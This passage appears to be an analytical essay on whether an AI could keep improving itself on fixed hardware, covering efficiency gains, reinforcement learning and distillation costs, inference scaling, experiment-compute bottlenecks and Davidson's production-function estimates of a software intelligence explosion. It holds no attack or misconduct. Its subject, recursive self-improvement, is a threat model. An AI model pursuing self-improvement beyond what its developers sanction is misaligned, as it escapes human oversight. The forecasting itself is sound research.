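At 3-fold a year, efficiency doubles every 7.6 months. At 15-fold a year it would have to double every 3.1 months, or about 2.5 times as often. The answer changes with the assumed rate:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Growth in effective compute while hardware grows 5-fold | Speed-up needed on fixed hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10-fold | 3.3 times |
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 2.5 times |
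| 6-fold | 30-fold | 1.9 times |
| 10-fold | 50-fold | 1.7 times |

If the high estimates of efficiency growth are right, developers already depend less on additional chips, and an AI would need a smaller speed-up to do without them.

These numbers seem to weaken the objection from rising cost. Suppose again that each successor needs ten times the effective compute of the last. If hardware grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, a developer achieves that tenfold increase about every 10 months. If hardware is fixed and efficiency still grows 3-fold, it takes about 25 months. The third successor would then arrive after a little over six years, and its training run would take no longer than the first model's 13 days. With unchanged methods, that run alone would have taken 36 years. These estimates don't assume that AI speeds up research. If AI made efficiency improve 2.5 times as fast, the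 gap between successors would return to 10 months even on fixed hardware, and a larger speed-up would shorten it further.

Scale-dependent savings make it harder to sustain growth on fixed hardware. Suppose new methods gave only a 2-fold yearly gain, and larger runs added another 1.5-fold by making existing methods more effective. On fixed hardware, the 1.5-fold gain would disappear. Progress on new methods would then have to be ln 15 / ln 2, or 3.9, times as fast to keep up 15-fold yearly growth. The true split for current frontier models is unknown.

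### Why developers spent the savings on larger runs

A developer that finds a 3-fold saving can train the same model with a third of the compute, or a better model with the same compute. AI companies compete to have the best model, and investors have given them money for more chips, so the leaders have usually chosen the better model and also made the run larger. Efficient methods make larger runs more attractive because each additional chip does more useful work, especially with methods like the transformer, which save the most in the largest runs.

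Below the frontier, developers used the same savings to make small, cheap models. Mertens and colleagues find that the least compute any major developer used to reach a fixed, low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold over the period they studied. With smaller developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold.

Improvement at the frontier came mostly from more compute. The best model in the study was Llama 2 70B at the start and GPT-4.5 at the end. Mertens and colleagues attribute 88% of GPT-4.5's performance to its scale, and calculate that scale alone could account for the whole improvement between the two.

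They estimate that top models' training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, which seems too high. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP by the standard approximation (6 × parameters × tokens). The higher of Epoch AI's two estimates for GPT-4.5 is only about 250 times that. But 250-fold growth is still far more than the 7.5-fold gain from shared methods, so the general conclusion probably holds.

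No leading developer tried to work with the same number of chips for several years, so it is unclear whether the larger runs were necessary. If one had, its researchers would have had less reason to work on keeping enormous runs stable and more reason to look for efficiency gains at a fixed size, though nobody knows how many they would have found.

Some progress is possible without larger training runs. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 had five years earlier and scores far higher on MMLU. From comparisons like this, Epoch AI estimates that training efficiency improves 2- to 5-fold a year. But by 2025 OpenAI had much larger models that could have helped produce gpt-oss-20b's training data. An AI building the most capable model yet would not have that advantage.

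The 2025 capability scale allows a rough estimate of how fast the whole field might have progressed with fixed training compute. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Ho and colleagues calculate that better methods and data alone would have added about 0.3 units a year, a little over half as much, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. They assume that compute savings are equally large in small and large training runs. If many of the savings depended on growing compute, progress with fixed compute would have been slower.

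## Improving a model without a larger pretraining run

The loss formula and most estimates of efficiency gains describe models trained from random starting values. Developers can also improve an existing model through reinforcement learning, distillation or continued training, or by letting it reason longer when it is used. If these methods continue to need little compute, a successor would need far less compute than people assume when they object that costs will rise.

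### Building on an existing model

In reinforcement learning on graded tasks, the model writes many attempts at each problem, usually reasoning at length before it answers, and a program grades them. Training then makes the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes 6, or 8 in total. Suppose the example model with 100 billion active parameters makes 100 attempts at each of 100,000 problems and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt. That comes to 10¹¹ tokens and

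8 × 10¹¹ × 10¹¹ = 8 × 10²² FLOP,

less than 1% of the 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP that pretraining took. The share of chip time is larger, because chips run less efficiently when they generate text. The developer also needs good graded tasks, which take skilled people to build.

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A strong model writes worked solutions, the developer throws out the wrong ones, and a second model learns to predict the rest. The second model learns something from every token, whereas reinforcement learning often gives only one grade for an attempt thousands of tokens long. If the example model wrote a million solutions of 10,000 tokens each and a model a tenth of its size trained on all of them, the whole process would take about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.03% of the pretraining run.

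Distillation usually produces a model weaker than its teacher, but a developer can also use it to improve a model by making the model its own teacher. The developer lets the model think about each problem for a long time, keeps the best answers, and trains it to produce answers of that quality quickly. The improved model can then find even better answers when it thinks for a long time, and the cycle repeats. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go in much this way, by training on the results of its own searches. Researchers call the cycle iterated distillation and amplification. The *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes it as a possible form of recursive self-improvement. The developer must be able to tell good answers from bad ones, so the method should work best on tasks that also suit reinforcement learning.

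In continued training, the developer resumes pretraining on more text, often newer or better selected. Training the example model on another trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifteenth of the compute used in its original run. DeepSeek has built a series of stronger models from one base model. Epoch AI rates them on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scored 133. R1, released a month later and made from the same base mainly by reinforcement learning, scored 140. V3.2, which DeepSeek built after continuing to train that base and released in December 2025, scored 146.

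With longer reasoning, a model works through intermediate steps, checks them and tries other approaches before it answers, without any change to its parameters. An answer of 30,000 tokens requires 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP from the example model, 30 times as much as one of 1,000 tokens. Each answer uses little compute compared with training, but 1.5 billion such answers would use as much as the pretraining run.

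In an early test, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 75.7% of a set of visual puzzles within the standard spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times the compute, according to François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize (quoted in Willison, 2024). The additional compute roughly halved the number of mistakes.

### GPT-4o and o3

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025. Their pretraining losses are almost equal, but their capability scores are far apart. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, used comparisons like this to argue that loss alone is a poor basis for limits on AI development. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer and helped write the 2020 study of scaling laws, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures:

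| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The scores come from Anthropic's version of the ECI. Epoch AI's own scores are 128.8 for GPT-4o and 147.1 for o3, a gap of 18 points instead of 22. Models without reasoning training had been improving by about 6 points a year. Even the smaller gain would have taken about three years at that rate, and OpenAI made it in 11 months.

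In the same period, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with a larger pretraining run. Epoch AI estimates that it used three to ten times as much training compute as GPT-4. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss and scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, which was less than half of o3's improvement.

OpenAI has not said exactly how it made o3. The best guess in AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* is that OpenAI trained existing base models with high-quality examples and reinforcement learning on automatically graded problems. The nearly equal losses fit that account.

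Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. The scores don't isolate its contribution, because o3 also writes far more text before it answers, and GPT-4o might have gained little from writing as much. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, similarly hypothesises that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so benchmark scores can rise while loss hardly changes.

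Anthropic also improved its models this way. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

Training runs at the frontier also stayed smaller than many people assumed. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP per training run, including models that had advanced the frontier. That is under a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. Better pretraining methods must have contributed to this progress along with post-training.

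A good base model still matters. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the other methods mostly harness intelligence that pretraining creates. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), Vladimir Ivanov tried to measure how much models improve when the base does not. He used 19 open-weight reasoning models (ones whose parameters anyone can download) released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% interval 35 to 75%) of the rate at which the best open-weight models improved overall.

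By this estimate, a developer that never improved its base model could still progress at about half speed. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models. One reason it might not is that only developers behind the frontier can train on a stronger model's outputs.

### Did reasoning models speed up progress?

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared progress before and after reasoning models on four measures:

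| Measure | What it covers | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks combined | Strong evidence |
| METR time horizon, on a logarithmic scale | Length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time | Strong evidence |
| Combined mathematics index | Several mathematics tests | Strong evidence |
| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning problems | None found |

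Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a given date, checked how well each predicted the following months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. On the three measures that accelerated, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

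WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't concentrated on such restricted conditions. Only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so a change of pace is hard to detect. The three other measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers automatically. Much of AI research is programming, but choosing which experiment to run is much harder to grade.

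The study can't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause, because models also began reasoning for longer before answering in the same few months. In late 2026, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist noted in the post series *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's best models began improving about twice as fast only in late 2025. If Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning later, the method sped up each company's progress once, and neither trend shows that it keeps making progress faster.

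### What a tenfold increase buys

Reinforcement learning used little compute at first because developers did so little of it. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated its returns using AIME scores he read off charts that OpenAI had published for o1 and o3. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong school students. The odds in the last column are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones.

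| What OpenAI increased | Increase in compute | AIME score | Change in odds per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning at use, o1 | 100-fold | 20% to 80% | 4-fold |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 | 100-fold | 33% to 66% | 2-fold |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 and o3 | 10,000-fold | 26% to 88% | 2.1-fold |

Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold therefore gave about the same gain as tripling the reasoning, and matching the gain from 100 times the reasoning took 10,000 times the reinforcement learning.

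Reinforcement learning compute grew much faster than pretraining compute. Ord estimates that o3 used about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. Pretraining compute, growing 5-fold a year, takes 17 months to increase tenfold. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that reinforcement learning had caught up with pretraining. Epoch AI's compute estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4, which share a base model, imply that reinforcement learning's share was smaller, about 40%.

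What each further tenfold increase costs depends on how much reinforcement learning a developer already does:

| Reinforcement learning compared with pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase in the total from the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09-fold |
| Equal | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 10 times | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 100 times | 101 | 9.2-fold |

The first increases in reinforcement learning added little to total compute because reinforcement learning used much less than pretraining. In October 2025, Ord expected perhaps one more tenfold increase of this kind. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, each further doubling of the odds of success on a test like AIME takes nearly ten times the total compute, so the objection that progress requires ever more compute applies again. Ord estimates that a gain as large as the one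 from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times the pretraining compute, would take a million times the reinforcement learning compute.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls this evidence thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, and Ord had few points from which to measure a slope. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of total compute. Epoch AI cites an experiment, at much smaller scale, in which a better algorithm more than doubled the slope. If the slope doubles, a gain that had required 10,000 times as much compute requires only 100 times as much.

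Progress did not slow after Ord's warning. The highest ECI score rose from 150 in October 2025 to 162 in June 2026. This doesn't refute the estimate, because developers had also returned to pretraining. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell about seven times faster from early 2026 than in the years before.

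### More compute per task, or longer tasks?

Ord's second worry is the cost of using the models. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, he argues that the first reasoning models gained only a little from better thinking with the same number of tokens, and that most of the improvement came from being able to use much longer chains of reasoning, about 30 times longer in one example. A developer can spread the one-time cost of training over all users, but has to pay for reasoning each time the model is used.

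Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that a model can cost more per task either because it is doing larger tasks or because it is using more compute for the same amount of work. To distinguish the two, Redwood, which works on AI safety, compares the model's cost with what a person would charge. Suppose an older model spends $5 on a task that would take a person an hour and cost $100. If a newer model spends $50 on a ten-hour task worth $1,000, it costs ten times more but still 5% of what the person would charge, because the task is ten times larger. If it spends $500 on that task, its cost rises to half the person's, and another tenfold increase would make the model more expensive than the person.

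Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the $50 kind, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its charts illustrate the idea with invented data, so they aren't evidence for it. A reader suggested testing it by checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can complete.

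Epoch AI agrees with Ord that new abilities often require long, expensive outputs at first, but expects the cost to fall quickly. A score of about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with one OpenAI model in April 2025 and 5 million with another that December. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. Overall, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. The real fall may be smaller, because small distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real work.

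Better chips explain only a small part of the fall in cost. A dollar buys 1.35 to 1.49 times as much computing each year, so on fixed hardware the cost would still drop about 3- to 7-fold. These savings help anyone who can use last year's ability, but self-improvement mostly requires a system's newest and most expensive ability, at the launch price.

### Researchers and successors on the same chips

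A self-improving AI would do its own research, and the 20,000 chips in the example run could run up to 400,000 copies of it at once. If the newest model needs 30 times as many tokens for the same piece of research, those 400,000 copies do only as much work as about 13,000 did before. They do as much work as before if the model uses the extra tokens to take on projects 30 times as large. The disagreement between Ord and Redwood is therefore also about how much research AI can do on a fixed number of chips.

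Longer reasoning also increases the compute needed to train the successor, because in reinforcement learning the model has to write out every attempt. In the example above, going from 10,000 to 300,000 tokens per attempt would raise the compute from 8 × 10²² to 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than a quarter of the pretraining run. Even at full training speed, that would occupy all the chips for three and a half days, during which no AI researcher could run. Using half the chips would take a week and let half the AI researchers keep running.

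More chips would not remove all of the delay. A model generating 100 tokens a second takes 50 minutes to produce an attempt of 300,000 tokens. A thousand rounds of reinforcement learning, run one after another, would take about 35 days. Developers can overlap the rounds somewhat, but then the model learns partly from attempts by an outdated version of itself.

Running the model with less compute frees chips for research and reduces the compute needed for each attempt in training. Research also differs from most uses of AI in that a result has to be found only once. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* raises the possibility that a single $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not. At $2 per chip-hour, that query would occupy the 20,000 chips for two and a half hours. If it found a training method that shortened the 13-day run by even 1%, or about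 three hours, training the first successor would save more chip time than the query used.

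## Experiment compute: can research labour replace it?

An AI that thinks of a better training method still has to test it. No theory accurately predicts how a change in design or data will affect a large model, so researchers train models with and without the change and compare them. They usually also have to tune the settings of both versions, repeat runs to average out chance, and try several model sizes, because a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. The scaling-law studies by Hoffmann and colleagues and by Porian and colleagues together took more than 1,300 training runs.

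### Where the compute goes

AI companies use most of their research and development (R&D) compute for work other than final training runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared total R&D compute spending with the estimated cost of the runs that produced released models. They had data for OpenAI and for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their accounts when they went public in January 2026. Epoch AI has estimated how Anthropic divided its spending in 2025, but not the share that went to final runs.

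| Company and period | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final runs | Spending on serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $1.8 billion |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | unknown | $2.7 billion |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | not estimated |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | not estimated |

The rest of the R&D compute went to experiments of various sizes, generating synthetic data, trial runs for the final training run, and models the companies never released.

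Anthropic still spent most of its compute budget on R&D in the first half of 2026. It spent $8.9 billion on compute in that period, less than a third of it on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

These figures are rough. OpenAI's come from documents it showed investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter. The documents also spread the cost of research compute over "multiple years", which Epoch AI took to mean two. MiniMax's high share depends on a guess about one video model. Without that model, the share would be about 12%, close to the other two.

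Shares of spending also differ from shares of computation. Chips sit idle more often during research than during final runs, because jobs fail and researchers stop to look at results. If OpenAI's experiments kept chips half as busy as its final runs did, the final runs would account for about 17% of the FLOP, compared with 9.6% of the spending.

Even so, experiments use several times as much compute as final runs. An AI that could predict which ideas would work, without testing them, could put nearly all of that compute into the final run and make it several times larger on the same chips. Companies behind the frontier can already skip some experiments by copying what worked for the leaders. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this in the three companies' figures. MiniMax's figures fit the idea, but Z.ai's do not.

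AI systems already do some of the research. Anthropic proposes tracking how much in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimated that AI-driven research used about 12% of its AI R&D compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

### A queue for the same chips

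If a company could run millions of AI systems as researchers, they would all have to share the same chips for their experiments. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports estimates from people who do AI research of how much faster progress would be if research labour were abundant. Most said the main limit would be how long experiments take to run. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute, so more labour would not help very much.

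Suppose the company uses half of the example cluster's 20,000 chips to run 200,000 AI researchers and the other half for their experiments. A trial one hundredth the size of the 13-day run would take just over six hours on the experimental half, so the company could finish about four a day. If every researcher wanted to run one, the last would wait more than 140 years.

If each trial is a millionth the size of the full run, it uses 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, slightly more than it took to train the original transformer in 2017. The same chips can finish about 38,000 of these trials a day, enough for each researcher to run one every five days. How far labour can replace compute therefore depends a great deal on how small a useful experiment can be.

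### A formula for the bottleneck

Economists have a standard formula for production with two inputs, which Tom Davidson of Forethought applies to AI research:

Y = [aKᵖ + (1 − a)Lᵖ]^(1/p)

K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour, and Y is the pace at which software improves. All three are measured relative to today, so each starts at 1. The weight a measures the importance of compute. At today's levels, 1% more compute raises the pace by about a%.

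The exponent p determines how well one input can replace the other:

- If p is 1, the formula is a weighted sum. A company short of compute can make up for it with enough labour.
- As p approaches 0, the formula becomes KᵃL^(1 − a). More labour always speeds up progress, but each further gain takes more of it. This is called the Cobb-Douglas case.
- If p is negative, the inputs are complements, and a fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on the pace.

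The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − p), so the inputs are complements when it is below 1.

To see where the ceiling comes from, take equal weights, today's compute and p = −0.2:

Y = (0.5 + 0.5 × L^(−0.2))^(−5)

With a thousand times today's labour, L^(−0.2) is 0.25 and the pace is about 10 times today's. With a million times the labour, it is 0.06 and the pace is about 24 times. With unlimited labour, the term disappears and leaves

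Y = 0.5^(−5) = 2⁵ = 32

Any number of perfect researchers could therefore speed up progress at most 32 times. Doubling the compute would double the ceiling.

| p | Elasticity | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With a million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
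| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Davidson heard that economists' estimates of p for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100. Epoch AI had used an elasticity of 0.7, estimated for American manufacturing, to argue that compute would soon stop a software intelligence explosion, though it admitted that it knew of no good estimate for AI research. An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a p of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6.

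Progress could still be rapid even if extra labour could speed up research by at most 6-fold. If efficiency improves 3-fold a year, research has to go about 2.5 times as fast to make up for a halt in hardware growth. With p = −0.4, that takes about 11 times today's labour. Reaching that speed through labour alone would be impossible only if p were near −1.

A software intelligence explosion needs much more. Davidson defines one as an increase of at least 100,000-fold in effective compute within a year, without new hardware. If efficiency now improves 3-fold a year, progress would have to become 10.5 times as fast. With p = −0.2, that takes about a thousand times today's labour, and with p = −0.4 no amount of labour is enough. If efficiency already improves 10-fold a year, which was Ho's best guess, progress would only have to become five times as fast, which is possible even with p = −0.4.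 These figures leave out diminishing returns, which would raise the labour needed.

The weight a has a large effect on the ceiling, though Davidson treats it as less important than p and sets it at one half throughout. With p still at −0.2, a weight of 0.3 on compute raises the ceiling from 32 to about 410, and a weight of 0.7 lowers it to 6.

The formula also treats labour and compute as separate, although AI researchers run on chips too. In the Cobb-Douglas case with equal weights, the best way to split a fixed stock of chips is to use half to run the researchers and half to run their experiments. After that, adding labour means running fewer experiments, unless the AI needs less compute to run or gets better at research.

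### Four laboratories, two answers

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research directly. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

Their method uses the way companies respond to prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to staff, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use more compute per employee. If the two are good substitutes, the shift will be large. For a company that always picks the cheapest mix, the formula implies

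ln(research compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu estimated it in two ways:

| What counts as the compute input | Estimated elasticity | Standard error | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research compute | 2.58 | 0.34 | Labour replaces compute easily |
| Number of experiments near the size of a frontier training run | −0.10 | 0.18 | Labour can't replace experiments at all |

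The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate of −0.10 is close enough to zero that the difference could be due to chance. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

The answers differ because the price of a FLOP fell while the size of a frontier run grew. If the price of a FLOP halves, wages stay the same and frontier runs become ten times larger, compute becomes cheaper relative to staff, but an experiment the size of a frontier run costs five times as much as before. In the data, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If the input is compute, its share of spending rose as it became cheaper, as would happen if it could replace staff. If the input is frontier-sized experiments, their share rose as they became more expensive, which suggests that staff could not replace them.

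Better training methods let a company run more experiments only if those experiments don't have to come close to its best model. When training becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability. But it can also train a better final model with the same chips, so an experiment that has to come close to that model takes as large a share of the company's compute as before. If such experiments are essential, Whitfill and Wu show that a software intelligence explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as methods improve. They consider this fairly implausible, because progress would then have exploded even with a constant number of human researchers.

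The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years. OpenAI reportedly spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and they assumed the same ratio for every company in every year. This fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments in advance, so the second estimate tests how companies responded to prices without data on how many such experiments they ran. Whitfill and Wu warn that it could be badly wrong.

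The ratio of one to three is probably misleading too. Wu's later work with Denain found that final runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending, so much of the "training" budget must have paid for experiments and other preparation. An error in the ratio affects the estimated elasticity only if the ratio was wrong by a different factor in different years, and nobody has published how the ratio changed over the decade.

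The other inputs are also weak. The staff figures include people who do no research, many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and the chips assigned to each company and year are partly guesswork. Companies also scaled up training compute steadily over the period, so its effect is hard to separate from that of prices. The study makes a good case that the definition of an experiment matters more than the existing data, but neither of its numbers is a sound basis for a forecast.

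### Why the ceiling may be higher

One of Davidson's replies to the objection is that progress depends on the number of experiments, not on compute. A self-improving AI that doubles training efficiency can run twice as many experiments with models of a given ability on the same chips. The sceptic assumes that one essential input stays fixed, but here research labour and the number of experiments both grow.

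A sceptic can answer, in line with Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, that only experiments near the frontier count. Davidson counters that over the last ten years training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run far fewer near-frontier experiments. If such experiments had been the bottleneck, progress in methods should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. This is good evidence that researchers can learn from experiments well below the frontier. It is weaker evidence about what they could do with a fixed stock of chips, because total compute and the number of researchers both grew over the same years.

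Researchers can also get more from each experiment. They can stop a run as soon as it is clearly failing, design trials that answer several questions, speed up the code and use small models to predict the results of large ones. More labour makes all of this easier. Davidson argues that factories have few such options, since a maker of washing machines can't learn much by building a tiny one. Estimates from manufacturing may therefore overstate how tight a bottleneck compute is.

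Those estimates also measure the effect of adding more workers, not better or faster ones. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was six times, which is slightly above the ceiling for p = −0.4 even with no AI involved. This is only the guess of eight people, but it shows how much researchers value choosing the right experiments.

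The formula itself may be unreliable at such extremes. Economists usually estimate p from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two. Within that range, p makes almost no difference:

| p | Pace with twice the labour | Pace with a million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1,000 |
| −0.2 | 1.40 | 24 |
| −0.4 | 1.38 | 5.6 |
| −1 | 1.33 | 2.0 |

An economist would have to measure output to within a few percent to tell the first three rows apart, and then assume that the same curve continues for another five or six orders of magnitude. Nobody has tested the formula over such a range.

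Estimates over longer periods tend to give values of p closer to zero. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that this is because businesses with a sudden surplus of workers can't use them well at first, but in time reorganise their work to do so. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could make this adjustment in days or weeks. He also expects an AI company to choose whichever line of research needs the least compute. If large training experiments become a bottleneck, it can instead work on better data or on the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools.

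Davidson concludes that p for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0. Limited compute would then hardly slow the early stages of a software intelligence explosion, but could stop the later ones. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain within a year, despite the bottleneck, at 10 to 40%, and calls the numbers very tentative. They depend partly on his view that a ceiling below 10 is implausible, which he bases on thinking through what researchers could do and talking to some of them. The objection still stands if that intuition is wrong, and Davidson says a sceptic could reasonably argue for a low ceiling.

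### Ideas that small experiments miss

James Tillman, a research fellow at Forethought, has a more specific doubt about small experiments, which he and Davidson discussed on Forethought's podcast in November 2026. Breakthroughs such as the transformer and the mixture of experts help only at large scale, so automated researchers with small experiment budgets might not recognise the next one.

The transformer and the Chinchilla balance of parameters and data both save more compute in larger runs, but the transformer's saving would be easier for an AI with few chips to detect. According to Forethought's notes, the transformer's saving over an LSTM was already about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and grew to 28-fold at 10¹⁷, so a researcher who compared two small sizes could have guessed that it would keep growing. A direct comparison at 10²⁰ FLOP would have shown almost no saving from the Chinchilla balance.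 A run of that size takes less than 13 seconds on the example cluster, and the full run is 90,000 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues found the saving by fitting curves to hundreds of runs of different sizes, which took far less compute than a frontier run but far more than one small trial.

Some research can't be done with small models. A model that never succeeds at a task learns almost nothing from reinforcement learning on it, and small models stop improving at a lower level of performance. Experiments on reinforcement learning for hard tasks may therefore need a model close to the frontier. Tests of methods for keeping very large training runs stable may need one too.

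A University of Chicago team, writing for Epoch AI, studied this question by reviewing past research and running small tests. It found that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that researchers could not simply have scaled them up from small versions. The team concluded that a software intelligence explosion would be harder to achieve than it might seem.

Compute can also make up for a lack of judgement. A new method usually competes with an old one that people have spent years tuning. In a small trial, the new method may lose because of a badly chosen setting, and only an experienced researcher would see that it deserves another try. In a large run, it may save so much compute that even a poor version wins. According to the notes, a careless implementation of the transformer would still beat an LSTM by a wide margin at today's scale.

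By the same reasoning, an AI with very good judgement could find such methods with less compute. Davidson's case depends on judgement replacing compute in this way. Whether AIs will have that judgement is uncertain, because companies have few records of how good researchers choose experiments, and it takes large runs to find out which choices were right.

A company already at the frontier could run a trial of 10²³ FLOP, a third of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, in about three and a half hours on the example cluster. It could therefore easily find many methods that past researchers did not have enough compute to test, but it still could not find methods that need the largest runs of the future.

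### How much faster must researchers work?

By late 2026 there was some evidence from Anthropic, whose staff use AI heavily. METR had reported that the pace of capability gains there roughly doubled in a year. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) worked out how much AI must have sped up the researchers if it caused the doubling. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its investigation.

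The calculation starts from the two parts of effective compute. Physical compute keeps growing at its old pace, so efficiency gains have to provide all of the acceleration. If they normally account for a share f of progress and now come s times as fast, the overall pace is

(1 − f) + f × s

Setting this to 2 gives s = 1 + 1/f. Efficiency then has to improve 2.5 times as fast if f is two thirds, and 3 times as fast if f is one half, the value Forethought assumes in its simulations of a software intelligence explosion. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain. The growth rates of 5-fold a year for compute and 3-fold for efficiency would give about 3.5.

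The next step is from efficiency gains to labour. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, in the Cobb-Douglas form:

pace of efficiency gains = √(labour × experiment compute)

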